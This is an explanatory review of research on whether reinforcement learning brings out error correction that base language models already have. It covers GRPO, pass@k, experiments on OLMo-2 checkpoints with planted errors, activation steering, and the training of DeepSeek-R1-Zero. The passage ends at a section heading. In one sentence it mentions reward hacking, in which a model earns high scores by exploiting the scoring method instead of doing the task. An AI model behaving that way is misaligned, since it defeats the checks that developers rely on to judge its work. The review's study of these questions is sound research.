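# Can reinforcement learning bring out error correction that base language models already have, and how much compute does it take?

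## The question and the terms it needs

Self-correction means that a language model finds and corrects an error in its own output with no outside hint about where the error is. Base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, do this occasionally but unreliably. They do it far more often after reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely. This training may teach them the skill, or it may increase their use of a skill they already had.

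Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 as one step in a larger problem. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, and adds the two to get 398. The 58 should be 68. The model may carry 398 into the next line and get everything after it wrong, or it may write "wait, 17 × 4 is 68", change the total to 408 and continue. The same model can do either on different tries because it picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes. The question is what makes the correction more probable and how much compute that takes. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in hours of a named chip (GPU-hours).

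The answer also matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because a test can miss a skill that a little more training would bring out. Most of the open evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) working on mathematics, and it may not apply to much larger models or to tasks without an answer key.

### From base model to reinforcement learning

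Pre-training is the large first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, for example, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, usually supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and then reinforcement learning. Chat assistants are post-trained models, which matters when reading the older work on self-correction.

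In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores the model's own attempts. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) scored a mathematical answer 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, ran test cases on computer code, and added a reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. The team did not use a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because at large scale such judges invite reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. They also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

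The common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). One training step begins with a batch of problems. For each problem the current model writes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero the batch held 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, 512 in all. The check scores every rollout, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of its group:

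advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one step can move these probabilities, and a penalty term discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

If 2 of 16 rollouts get the right answer, the group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. With 8 of 16 right, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A rare success is therefore reinforced strongly, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about hard prompts where only a few samples succeed. But if all 16 rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing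 from that problem, so GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally.

This procedure can reinforce self-correction without explicitly rewarding it. When each rollout gets a single score, all its tokens get the same advantage. If rollouts that say "wait, 17 × 4 is 68" end in right answers more often than the others in their group, training makes the words that begin the correction more probable, along with everything else in those rollouts. Rollouts that multiply correctly the first time get the same reward, so a researcher cannot tell from a rising score alone whether the model is correcting itself more or making fewer mistakes to begin with.

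DeepSeek dropped PPO partly because a model may revise its answer as it writes. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* notes that such a prediction means little when the model may later contradict what it has written so far. Other groups have simplified GRPO further. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) started from a version without the drift penalty, using 48 problems with 16 rollouts each. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well on mathematics when they also left out the division by the standard deviation, so the essential part of the method is the comparison within the group.

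### Two behaviours under one name

Researchers use "self-correction" to mean two things. In one, the model gives a full answer, someone asks it to look again, and it gives a second answer. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. The model correctly calculates the product as 192 but gives the remainder as 1. It is then told that there might be an error in its solution and asked to rewrite it, and its second answer is 3, which is correct.

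The other behaviour is the repair in the multiplication example, which the model makes within one stretch of reasoning, without being asked to. This is the kind that DeepSeek reported in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It is distinct from reflection and backtracking. Reflection is any text in which a model re-examines earlier reasoning, whether or not the answer improves. Backtracking is dropping a line of reasoning partway through to try another.

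Corrections in a second answer are much easier to measure than corrections within a single answer, because the second answer can be compared with the first. Kumar and colleagues count the problems that go from wrong to right separately from those that go from right to wrong. Before their training, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, got 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. Between attempts, 4.6% of the problems went from wrong to right and 15.8% went from right to wrong. (They call this their "base model" because they had not yet trained it, but it was already post-trained.) To measure corrections within a single answer, the researcher has to decide which passages count as corrections.

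Error correction has three parts: detecting that something is wrong, locating the faulty step, and fixing it. Suppose a model gets 398 for 17 × 24 because it miscalculated 17 × 4. Noticing that 398 is not divisible by 17 detects the error, but the model must still trace it to 17 × 4 and find the correct value, 68.

A model can succeed at one of these parts and fail at another. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into worked reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. Even when a trained model caught one of its own errors, it often made the same mistake again. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, used a check against the reference answer to tell Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model with 8 billion parameters, that it had failed a reading question. The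 model then had to choose among five types of error before trying again. Knowing that its answer was wrong did not help the model much in working out why. It attributed the failure to formatting in 96 of 100 first diagnoses, and its accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when it reflected in free text. Zhou concedes that strict text matching counted small formatting slips as failures, so some of those diagnoses may have been correct, and 100 questions is a small sample.

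### What happened when people simply asked

In 2023 the usual way to get self-correction was to prompt for it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four chat models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on grade-school word problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

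| Model | Maths: first answer | After one review | After two | Common sense: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every score fell. Apart from GPT-3.5, each model answered only 200 questions per test, so a drop of two or three points could be chance, but the drops for GPT-3.5 on common sense and for Llama-2 on both tests are far too big to be chance. The wording of the request greatly affected the size of the drop. After one review, Llama-2 scored 58.0% on the maths when asked to "verify" its answer, compared with 43.5% under the default wording. None of the three wordings tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 raised either model's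 score above that of its first answers.

When the experimenters instead used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths questions and from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. On multiple choice, some of this gain is elimination, since a model that tries again only after a wrong answer has fewer options left. But the key mainly protected right answers from revision. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct, which is a failure of detection. The result comes from post-trained chat models answering on request, and it leaves open what a base model does in the middle of its own reasoning.

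Huang and colleagues also warn that apparent gains from reviewing an answer may come from the extra attempts it uses, which help by themselves. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another, producing nine responses in all, scored 83.0% on the word problems, while taking the most common answer among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

### Counting what several attempts can do

The usual measure of what a model can do with several tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it, a researcher draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c that succeed, and computes

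pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. Take the problem from before, with 16 attempts and 2 successes:

- For k = 1, there are 14 failures among 16 attempts, so pass@1 is 1 − 14/16 = 0.125.
- For k = 4, 1,001 of the 1,820 possible sets contain only failures, so pass@4 is 0.45.
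- For k = 8, it is 3,003 of 12,870, and pass@8 is 0.77.

The formula with combinations is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. A simpler method, which uses the observed success rate of 0.125 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.125)^k, gives estimates that are too low on average. Here it gives 0.41 for four attempts and 0.66 for eight.

A model that has a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 0.125 and a pass@8 of about 0.66. The higher pass@8 doesn't help someone who cannot tell which attempts are right. But if the model made eight independent attempts within one long answer and reliably recognised a correct one, its pass@1 would rise to about 0.66 without its having learned any new mathematics. Self-correction, where it works, can make occasional success dependable in this way, so a large gain in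 accuracy after reinforcement learning does not by itself show that the model learned to solve anything new.

### Three senses of "already there"

The claim that a base model already had a skill can mean three things, and different experiments bear on each.

"Already have" can mean that the skill appears in ordinary samples. If we draw a thousand answers from the base model with no special prompt, in some of them it makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer. We can test for this by sampling, using pass@k to measure correct answers and reading the text to count repairs. DeepSeek's team takes a similar view in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, saying that the pre-training text held a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model can produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning picks out the good ones. GRPO needs something like this to be true, at least by the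 time repairs start to spread, because it cannot reward a repair that never occurs in a rollout. The rate in the untrained model could still be close to zero if, for example, early training made answers longer and gave repairs more room to occur.

A base model can also be said to have a skill that is rare or missing in its ordinary samples but appears after a small nudge that does not itself supply the skill. Such a skill is a latent ability, and trying to bring one out is elicitation. The nudge can be a prompt, a change in how the model picks its next word, or brief training. The experiment is to apply the nudge to the base model and measure the recovery rate, which is the share of the gain from reinforcement learning that the nudge reproduces. If the base model scores 30%, the trained model 70% and the nudged model 54%, the recovery rate is 24/40, or 60%.

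A nudge shows that the model already had the skill only if the nudge doesn't supply the skill itself. Fine-tuning on thousands of worked corrections might teach the model to correct errors. A prompt to recheck a particular line contains no arithmetic, but it spares the model from having to detect and locate the error. Higher accuracy after a nudge can also mislead, because the nudge may only have gotten the model to state its answer in the format the checker expects.

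The last possibility is that the model represents the error internally but doesn't use that information. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These might differ systematically after a wrong step even when the model continues without correcting it. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether a step is wrong. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the error, but the model may not be able to act on it. A stronger test is to change the activations directly and check whether repairs become more frequent.

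Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar conjecture in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that base models build rich internal representations but use them only to predict the next token of internet text. He was interested in long projects, and estimated that models of the time could think coherently for some hundreds of tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human work. He asked what it would take to reach millions, and suggested that perhaps "a small amount of RL helps a model learn to error correct", and likewise to plan and to search over possible solutions. He thought pre-training would not have taught these skills because the internet has very little text in which someone records a complete inner monologue over a month of work.

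Aschenbrenner conjectured that the model already had "most of the raw capabilities", but he counted error correction among the "few extra skills" that a new kind of training would have to add. On that view, reinforcement learning teaches the model some habits for using knowledge it already has, and it needs little compute because there is little to teach. A stronger claim is that base models already correct themselves, but rarely. Aschenbrenner offered no experiment to support either claim.

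Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. *o1: a technical primer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists error correction first among the model's abilities, stating that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". OpenAI did not publish the training method, so outside researchers had to look for the origin of the skill in models whose base versions they could download and test.

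## Partly trained models shown faulty reasoning

If reinforcement learning created the ability to correct errors, a model trained without it should continue from a mistake without correcting it. Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They gave partly trained base models reasoning that led to a wrong answer and measured how often the models still reached the right one.

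The models came from the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at many points during pre-training. The team used 40 checkpoints: 19 from a model with 7 billion parameters, 10 from one with 13 billion and 11 from one with 32 billion. They had been trained on between 38 billion and about 6 trillion tokens. The team estimated pre-training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives a range from about 1.6 × 10²¹ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

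### Planted errors and the model's own

In one design the mistake comes from somebody else. For each question the experimenters

1. took a correct worked solution, from the dataset or from a stronger model;
2. had a stronger model alter it so that it ended in a wrong answer;
3. added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue from there;
4. marked the answer that the checkpoint arrived at.

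Solutions to grade-school word problems were altered in seven ways, such as changing a starting quantity or leaving out a step. In one problem, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic for three hours at $50 an hour. The altered solution correctly calculates $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, but gives the total as $80. Given this solution followed by "Wait," a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 353 billion tokens wrote that 80 was not the answer, that it had forgotten the mechanic, and that the total was $230, which is correct.

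The other design used the model's own mistakes. Each checkpoint answered the original question, and if it was wrong, the experimenters added "Wait," to its reasoning and let it continue. To compare checkpoints on the same questions, they kept only the questions that every checkpoint of a given size got wrong.

They did this with six datasets. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of 27 kinds of puzzle, mostly logical or verbal. Two datasets built from CRUXEval ask for the input or the output of a short program. GSM8K holds grade-school word problems, and GSM8K-Platinum is a cleaned-up version. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, so there was no reasoning to corrupt. The experimenters planted a misleading passage and a wrong answer instead.

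Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, classified a checkpoint's response as explicit reflection if the text acknowledged and addressed a mistake, whether or not the final answer was right. When its classifications were compared with human labels on three of the datasets, at least 95% of the cases it identified were correct, but it missed between 24% and 39% of the real cases. Any correct answer not classified as explicit reflection counted as implicit reflection, on the grounds that the checkpoint must somehow have got past the error.

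### What the checkpoints did

The table shows the size of each test, the number of checkpoints out of 40 that got at least one question right, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pre-training compute. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy rose in a straight line with that logarithm. The three test sizes listed for own errors are for the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models.

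| Dataset | Planted: questions | Checkpoints with a success | Correlation | Own errors: questions | Checkpoints with a success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 6,511 | 40 | 0.73 | 712, 988, 588 | 35 | 0.44 |
| CRUXEval, find input | 605 | 31 | 0.70 | 276, 260, 181 | 21 | 0.69 |
| CRUXEval, find output | 704 | 40 | 0.72 | 310, 313, 243 | 22 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | 9,070 | 40 | 0.84 | 140, 129, 68 | 28 | 0.26 |
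| GSM8K-Platinum | 8,223 | 40 | 0.84 | 113, 106, 50 | 26 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | 2,961 | 40 | 0.72 | 41, 83, 51 | 22 | 0.09 |

Of the 240 pairs of checkpoint and dataset, 231 had at least one success with planted errors, and the average correlation was 0.76. With the models' own errors, 154 pairs had at least one success, and the average correlation was 0.36. Those 154 are 64.2% of the pairs, but the paper describes them as 64.2% "of task attempts", which sounds like a success rate.

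A correlation shows how steadily accuracy rises but not how high it gets, and Shah and colleagues plot the accuracies without tabulating them. They report that on GSM8K-Platinum, most of the improvement with planted errors came from answers with explicit reflection. The correlation with compute was 0.86 for those answers and about zero for correct answers without it. They also tested fully trained base models from another family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better with planted errors.

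The word "Wait," is itself a hint that something may be wrong, so the team repeated the GSM8K-Platinum test with no trigger and with "Wait, I made a mistake". With no trigger, accuracy still rose as pre-training went on, although the models seldom mentioned an error. Telling the model outright that it had made a mistake raised accuracy a great deal. Results with plain "Wait," fell in between, and the team found that they fit a simple formula:

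accuracy with "Wait," = e × (accuracy when told of a mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy with no trigger)

Here e is the share of answers in which the model explicitly reflects after "Wait,". As an invented example, suppose a checkpoint reflects 40% of the time, scores 50% when told of a mistake and scores 10% with no trigger. The formula predicts a score of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%, with "Wait,". So "Wait," seems to help when it gets the model to write that something is wrong, after which the model does about as well as if it had been told so. Otherwise, the word makes little difference. More pre-training raised e.

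An appendix compares the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to the right and wrong final answers after the faulty reasoning, before any trigger. On GSM8K-Platinum, the checkpoints generally assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer. The gap shrank with training and almost closed for some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints, but it never reversed. Without a trigger, these models therefore tended to repeat a mistake that they could sometimes correct when prompted.

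### How much this proves

One success per dataset is a very low threshold. If a second try at a hard question succeeds 2% of the time for any reason, a checkpoint has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 questions. Some successes also need no insight, because seven of the 27 BBH tasks offer only two options, and a model that changes a wrong answer on those tasks gets the right one by elimination. Huang and colleagues' answer-key experiment had the same problem.

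Several examples printed in the paper show that the scoring was loose. In one question, a litre spills from 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, and the rest is mixed with 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The correct answer is 15 litres of water. A 13-billion-parameter checkpoint had got 14.67 because it treated the spilled litre as pure water. After "Wait," it wrote that 14.67 is not a whole number and rounded up to 15. The scoring counted this as a correct answer with explicit reflection. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if the correct string appeared anywhere in the response, so a checkpoint that gave pi to three places as both 3.142 and 3.141 was also marked correct.

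Other examples are convincing. In one, two children get 70 corn chips each and a third gets 15 more than that. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint had answered 210 for the total, and after "Wait," it added the missing 15 and got 225. There is no count of how many successes were like this one and how many were like the orange drink example.

Implicit reflection is even weaker evidence of error correction, because a checkpoint that ignores the faulty solution and solves the problem from scratch is counted as reflecting. Later checkpoints are better at arithmetic and recall more facts, so their accuracy on altered problems would rise even if they were no better at spotting mistakes. Explicit reflection is better evidence, since the text at least mentions an error.

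The most serious gap is that both designs used only incorrect reasoning, so a model that always followed "Wait," with "that's not right" would appear to detect every error. To tell whether the checkpoints recognised errors, the team would also have needed to add "Wait," to correct solutions and count how often the models changed them to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues' figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash show that this can happen more often than the correction of wrong answers.

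The study shows that a model doesn't need reinforcement learning to write "I forgot to include the cost of the mechanic" and then include it. This counters the claim that such self-correction first appears during reinforcement learning. The study doesn't show that base models can reliably tell good reasoning from bad.

### Why one's own errors are harder

Part of the difference between the two designs comes from how the team chose the questions. The own-error sets include only questions that every checkpoint of the same size got wrong, even the most trained one, so Shah and colleagues point out that these sets are especially hard. The sets also differ between model sizes, so a correlation across all 40 checkpoints is hard to interpret. The smallest set has only 41 questions, so one or two lucky answers can change the result.

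But there is also reason to expect a model to correct planted errors more easily than its own. A planted error is often a step the model was unlikely to write, so it is easier to detect. When the model makes an error itself, it has just given that step a high probability, and whatever made the step look right is still there when the model checks it. Wu and colleagues saw this in models trained on synthetic errors, which detected their own mistakes but then often repeated them.

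The results on models' own errors fit this explanation. The rate of explicit reflection rose fairly steadily with compute, with an average correlation of 0.72, while accuracy rose much less steadily. More training made the models more likely to question their answers, but this often didn't lead to a correction. The same can happen with planted errors. In a BBH puzzle about counting vegetables, the altered solution counted three cabbages as one and reached 10 instead of 12. A 32-billion-parameter checkpoint correctly recognized that the count was too low, but it wrote that it had forgotten the onion, which was already on the list, and answered 11.

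Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, ran a related test with no trigger word. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, changed a detail such as a decimal point or an operator, and the first model carried on as if the text were all its own. In a second condition the opening came from a different model. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that four of the models solved:

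| Model | No planted error | Error planted in its own text | Error planted in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

For most of the models, it hardly mattered who had written the surrounding text. The exception was QwQ, which its developers trained to reason at length. Silver and colleagues suggest that it only began checking itself when the opening was in its usual style. Even when a model had written the surrounding text, the error was inserted from outside. Silver and colleagues concede that this may make recovery artificially easy, and they would have preferred to insert wrong steps that the model was likely to generate. All seven models were post-trained, so the table doesn't show what pre-training alone provides. Unprompted correction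 was fragile in a small model, Command R7B, which solved 88% of the problems normally and about 10% after one detail was altered.

### Reflection nobody asked for

Both studies in this section give the model reasoning that already contains a mistake. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first measured how often a base model reflects unprompted. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and searched its answers for "wait", "recheck", "reconsider" and similar terms, which appeared in 0.6% of the answers. A version of the model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1 reflected in nearly every answer.

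Even 0.6% overstates how often the model corrected an error, because a keyword search counts reflection whether or not it leads to a correction. In the paper's example of spontaneous reflection, the base model is asked to find the first term of an increasing sequence of whole numbers whose thirteenth term is 2016. At its eighth step it writes that it should "reconsider" how the terms are related, but its final answer is 2, and the correct answer is 504.

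Zhu and colleagues then tried to raise the rate. They cut off each of the fine-tuned model's solutions just before the word "wait" and gave the base model the problem and the partial solution to continue. The base model produced a reflection word 18.6% of the time. They conclude that the ability was latent and needed the right context.

The probe changes several things at once. As intended, the base model gets better reasoning than it would have written. It also gets the chatty style of a reasoning model ("Okay, so I need to..."), and a base model continues text in the style it is given. The text also stops exactly where the fine-tuned model wrote "wait", which need not be after a mistake. In the paper's illustration, the fine-tuned model double-checks polar coordinates that are already correct. Zhu and colleagues report no rate for text cut off where the fine-tuned model continued without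 a pause, so it is hard to tell how much of the 18.6% is a response to the content and how much is imitation.

They also plotted the activations in two dimensions. Points just before a reflection word separated from similar points where no reflection followed, in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. The separation was clearest in the last layers, where a network has to represent the word it is about to write anyway. So the plots show that the base model represents a coming "wait", but they don't show whether it represents an error.

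Changing the activations was the more informative test. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the average activation at the non-reflecting points from the average at the reflecting ones, then amplified the base model's activations along that difference as it worked. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 27.5% to 36.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 44.8% to 56.8% for one with 7 billion, whereas forcing the word "wait" into the output added about two points or less. The models had no extra training, so in some sense they must already have been able to solve the additional problems. But the answers also became longer, and the team measured accuracy and length but didn't count corrected errors, so the gain could have come from more careful work the first time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 16.2% to 14.8%, so the improvement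 didn't carry over to every task.

### Where a base model could have learned it

Finished writing rarely shows a wrong step followed by its correction, because writers delete the mistakes they notice. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when pre-training text contains no corrections, and what changes when it contains many.

The models were trained from scratch on computer-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another, which allowed complete control of the data. All arithmetic used whole numbers modulo 23 so that calculation wouldn't be what made the problems hard. The typical mistake was to start defining a quantity before working out the quantities it depends on.

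Models trained only on error-free solutions still made this mistake, and their activations often reflected it. A probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to be computed, but most of those cases were easy. Just after the model had made a mistake, the probe detected it about 60% of the time.

Whenever the probe detected an error, Ye and colleagues had the model go back to the end of the previous sentence and try again, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest problems of one test, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 79.4%. Replacing the probe with a perfect detector brought it to 84.1%, and allowing 50 retries brought it to 86.2%. Detecting errors was therefore not enough to solve every problem, because the model could only fix a step by guessing again.

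Next, the researchers put mistakes into the pre-training text. Each solution step had a fixed probability of starting with a quantity that couldn't yet be computed, followed by a special marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. They kept the total number of tokens the same, so these models saw fewer problems. On the same hard problems, a model trained on flawless text scored 77.7%. Models trained with a 5% chance of an inserted mistake scored 83.9%, rising to 90.6% at 10% and 93.6% at 50%.

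Training on so many mistakes didn't lead the model to make more of them, because even with a 20% chance of a mistake the correct step is still the most likely continuation. Models trained at that rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. That is frequent enough to explain a gain of 14 points, but the inserted mistakes may also have taught the models which steps to avoid in the first place. The accuracy figures don't separate these two effects.

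Ye and colleagues' most important result for elicitation concerns a model pre-trained on flawless text. They fine-tuned it on mistakes and corrections with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Accuracy did not improve significantly in any configuration they tried. Fine-tuning all the parameters on enough data did improve accuracy, but they remark that this resembles additional pre-training. In their setting, light training was enough to bring out error detection, but the model had to be taught to correct errors.

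This result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning only has to bring out an existing skill. GRPO reinforces what appears in rollouts, and a model that was never trained on the "go back" marker will practically never produce it. But the synthetic text is an extreme case. Ye and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning, and a real base model has been trained on an enormous amount of text in which someone says "no, that's wrong" and gives the right answer. Shah and colleagues were surprised at how much explicit reflection their checkpoints had learned from ordinary web text, and they left it to later work to find out which kinds of text were responsible. Developers can also add reflection to the training data deliberately, as *Beyond Safe Data* does to make models safer, so a base model's reflection may be the result of that choice.

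Shah and colleagues suggest that once a model's self-reflection passes some threshold during pre-training, further training is likely to turn it into a capable reasoner. Running the same reinforcement learning from several of the 40 checkpoints could show where it starts to work, but their experiments did not go beyond pre-training.

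## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the model it was trained from

DeepSeek-V3-Base occasionally reflects on its own work, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from it with reinforcement learning, does so often. When DeepSeek described R1-Zero in January 2025, the model seemed to have learned to check its work from reinforcement learning alone, because nobody had shown it worked examples of reflection after pre-training. Other researchers then found the base model's occasional reflection by sampling its responses.

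### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek deliberately left out supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, later published in *Nature*, human-written solutions often omit the steps where the writer checks and reconsiders, so a model that imitates these solutions may never learn those steps. The team gave the base model only a short template with instructions to reason and then answer, but none to check or reconsider its work. The rewards for accuracy and format had equal weight.

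Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts, and took roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there.

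Answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length wasn't part of the reward. Part of this growth happened because the team doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore began training the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. R1-Zero was trained without these examples, so it is the better test of what reinforcement learning does by itself.

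### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's team used "aha moment" for two things. One is a passage that an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote while trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", returns to the original equation and starts the derivation again.

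The algebra printed before the interruption is correct. Rechecking it still makes sense, because squaring an equation can introduce false solutions, but the printed passage only repeats the first squaring and breaks off before reaching an answer. It is an example of reflection without error correction.

The team also called a sudden rise in R1-Zero's use of the word "wait" an "aha moment". The model hardly used the word early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. The length limit doubled at about that step, so longer answers may account for some of the rise. The team also counted ten reflective words chosen by three people, and the total rose five- to sevenfold over training. The list includes "but", "however" and "evaluate", which are common in mathematical writing that contains no mistakes.

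### Sampling the base model

Within days of the release, several groups reported aha moments in small reproductions of R1-Zero. In a February pilot study, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked whether the kinds of base models these groups used already reflected before any reinforcement learning. They took 500 MATH problems, spread evenly across subjects and difficulty levels, and sampled eight answers to each problem at each of ten temperatures, for a total of 40,000 answers per model. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from the probabilities it has computed.

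The team looked for phrases such as "recheck", "let's try again" and "let's think again", and had people verify them. They excluded "wait" because it often appeared without reflection. Every base model they list except Llama-3.1-8B used such phrases, and the Qwen2.5 models used them most. At higher temperatures, the models showed reflection on more of the 500 questions. This matters for R1-Zero because DeepSeek sampled its rollouts at a temperature of 1.

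The pilot study didn't include DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), using 500 MATH problems and R1-Zero's own template. They also improved the detection of reflection by searching for 15 phrases and having GPT-4o-mini read each answer, since each method made errors that the other could catch. The phrase search wrongly matched an answer that was only trying whole numbers in turn, because it contained the instruction to increase k "and check again". GPT-4o-mini wrongly classified as reflection an answer that ruled out 496 because it isn't a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492.

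DeepSeek-V3-Base produced what the paper calls "a decent amount of self-reflections". Liu and colleagues chart the counts for each model and temperature. They count a question if at least one of its eight answers contains reflection, which makes rare behaviour look common, as the one-success threshold did for the OLMo-2 checkpoints. The counts also depend on the word list. In March the team reported that Llama models often wrote "think again", although the pilot study had found no reflective phrases in Llama-3.1-8B.

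The paper prints three examples from DeepSeek-V3-Base. In one, "Aha!" introduces a trigonometric identity, so it marks a new idea rather than a correction. In another, the model writes that its equations may contain an error and proposes to verify the conditions of the problem. The third is closer to self-correction. While counting the elements in the first rows of Pascal's triangle, the model writes "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gives a formula equal to n(n + 1)/2, which is correct.

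The awkward silence reads like text from an internet forum, and it may well have come from one. DeepSeek trained the base model on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data ended in July 2024, before the release of o1, so these answers presumably came from ordinary chat models. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the models they tested to answer a question given without a template. They took this as a sign that it was a nearly pure base model. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time and may have seen question-and-answer text in pre-training.

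DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced reflective language before reinforcement learning. GRPO could reinforce this language from the start, since even a phrase that occurs in one rollout in a thousand would appear about once every two steps. This doesn't show that the early reflections were useful, or that they caused R1-Zero's improvement in mathematics.

### Longer answers are weak evidence of reflection

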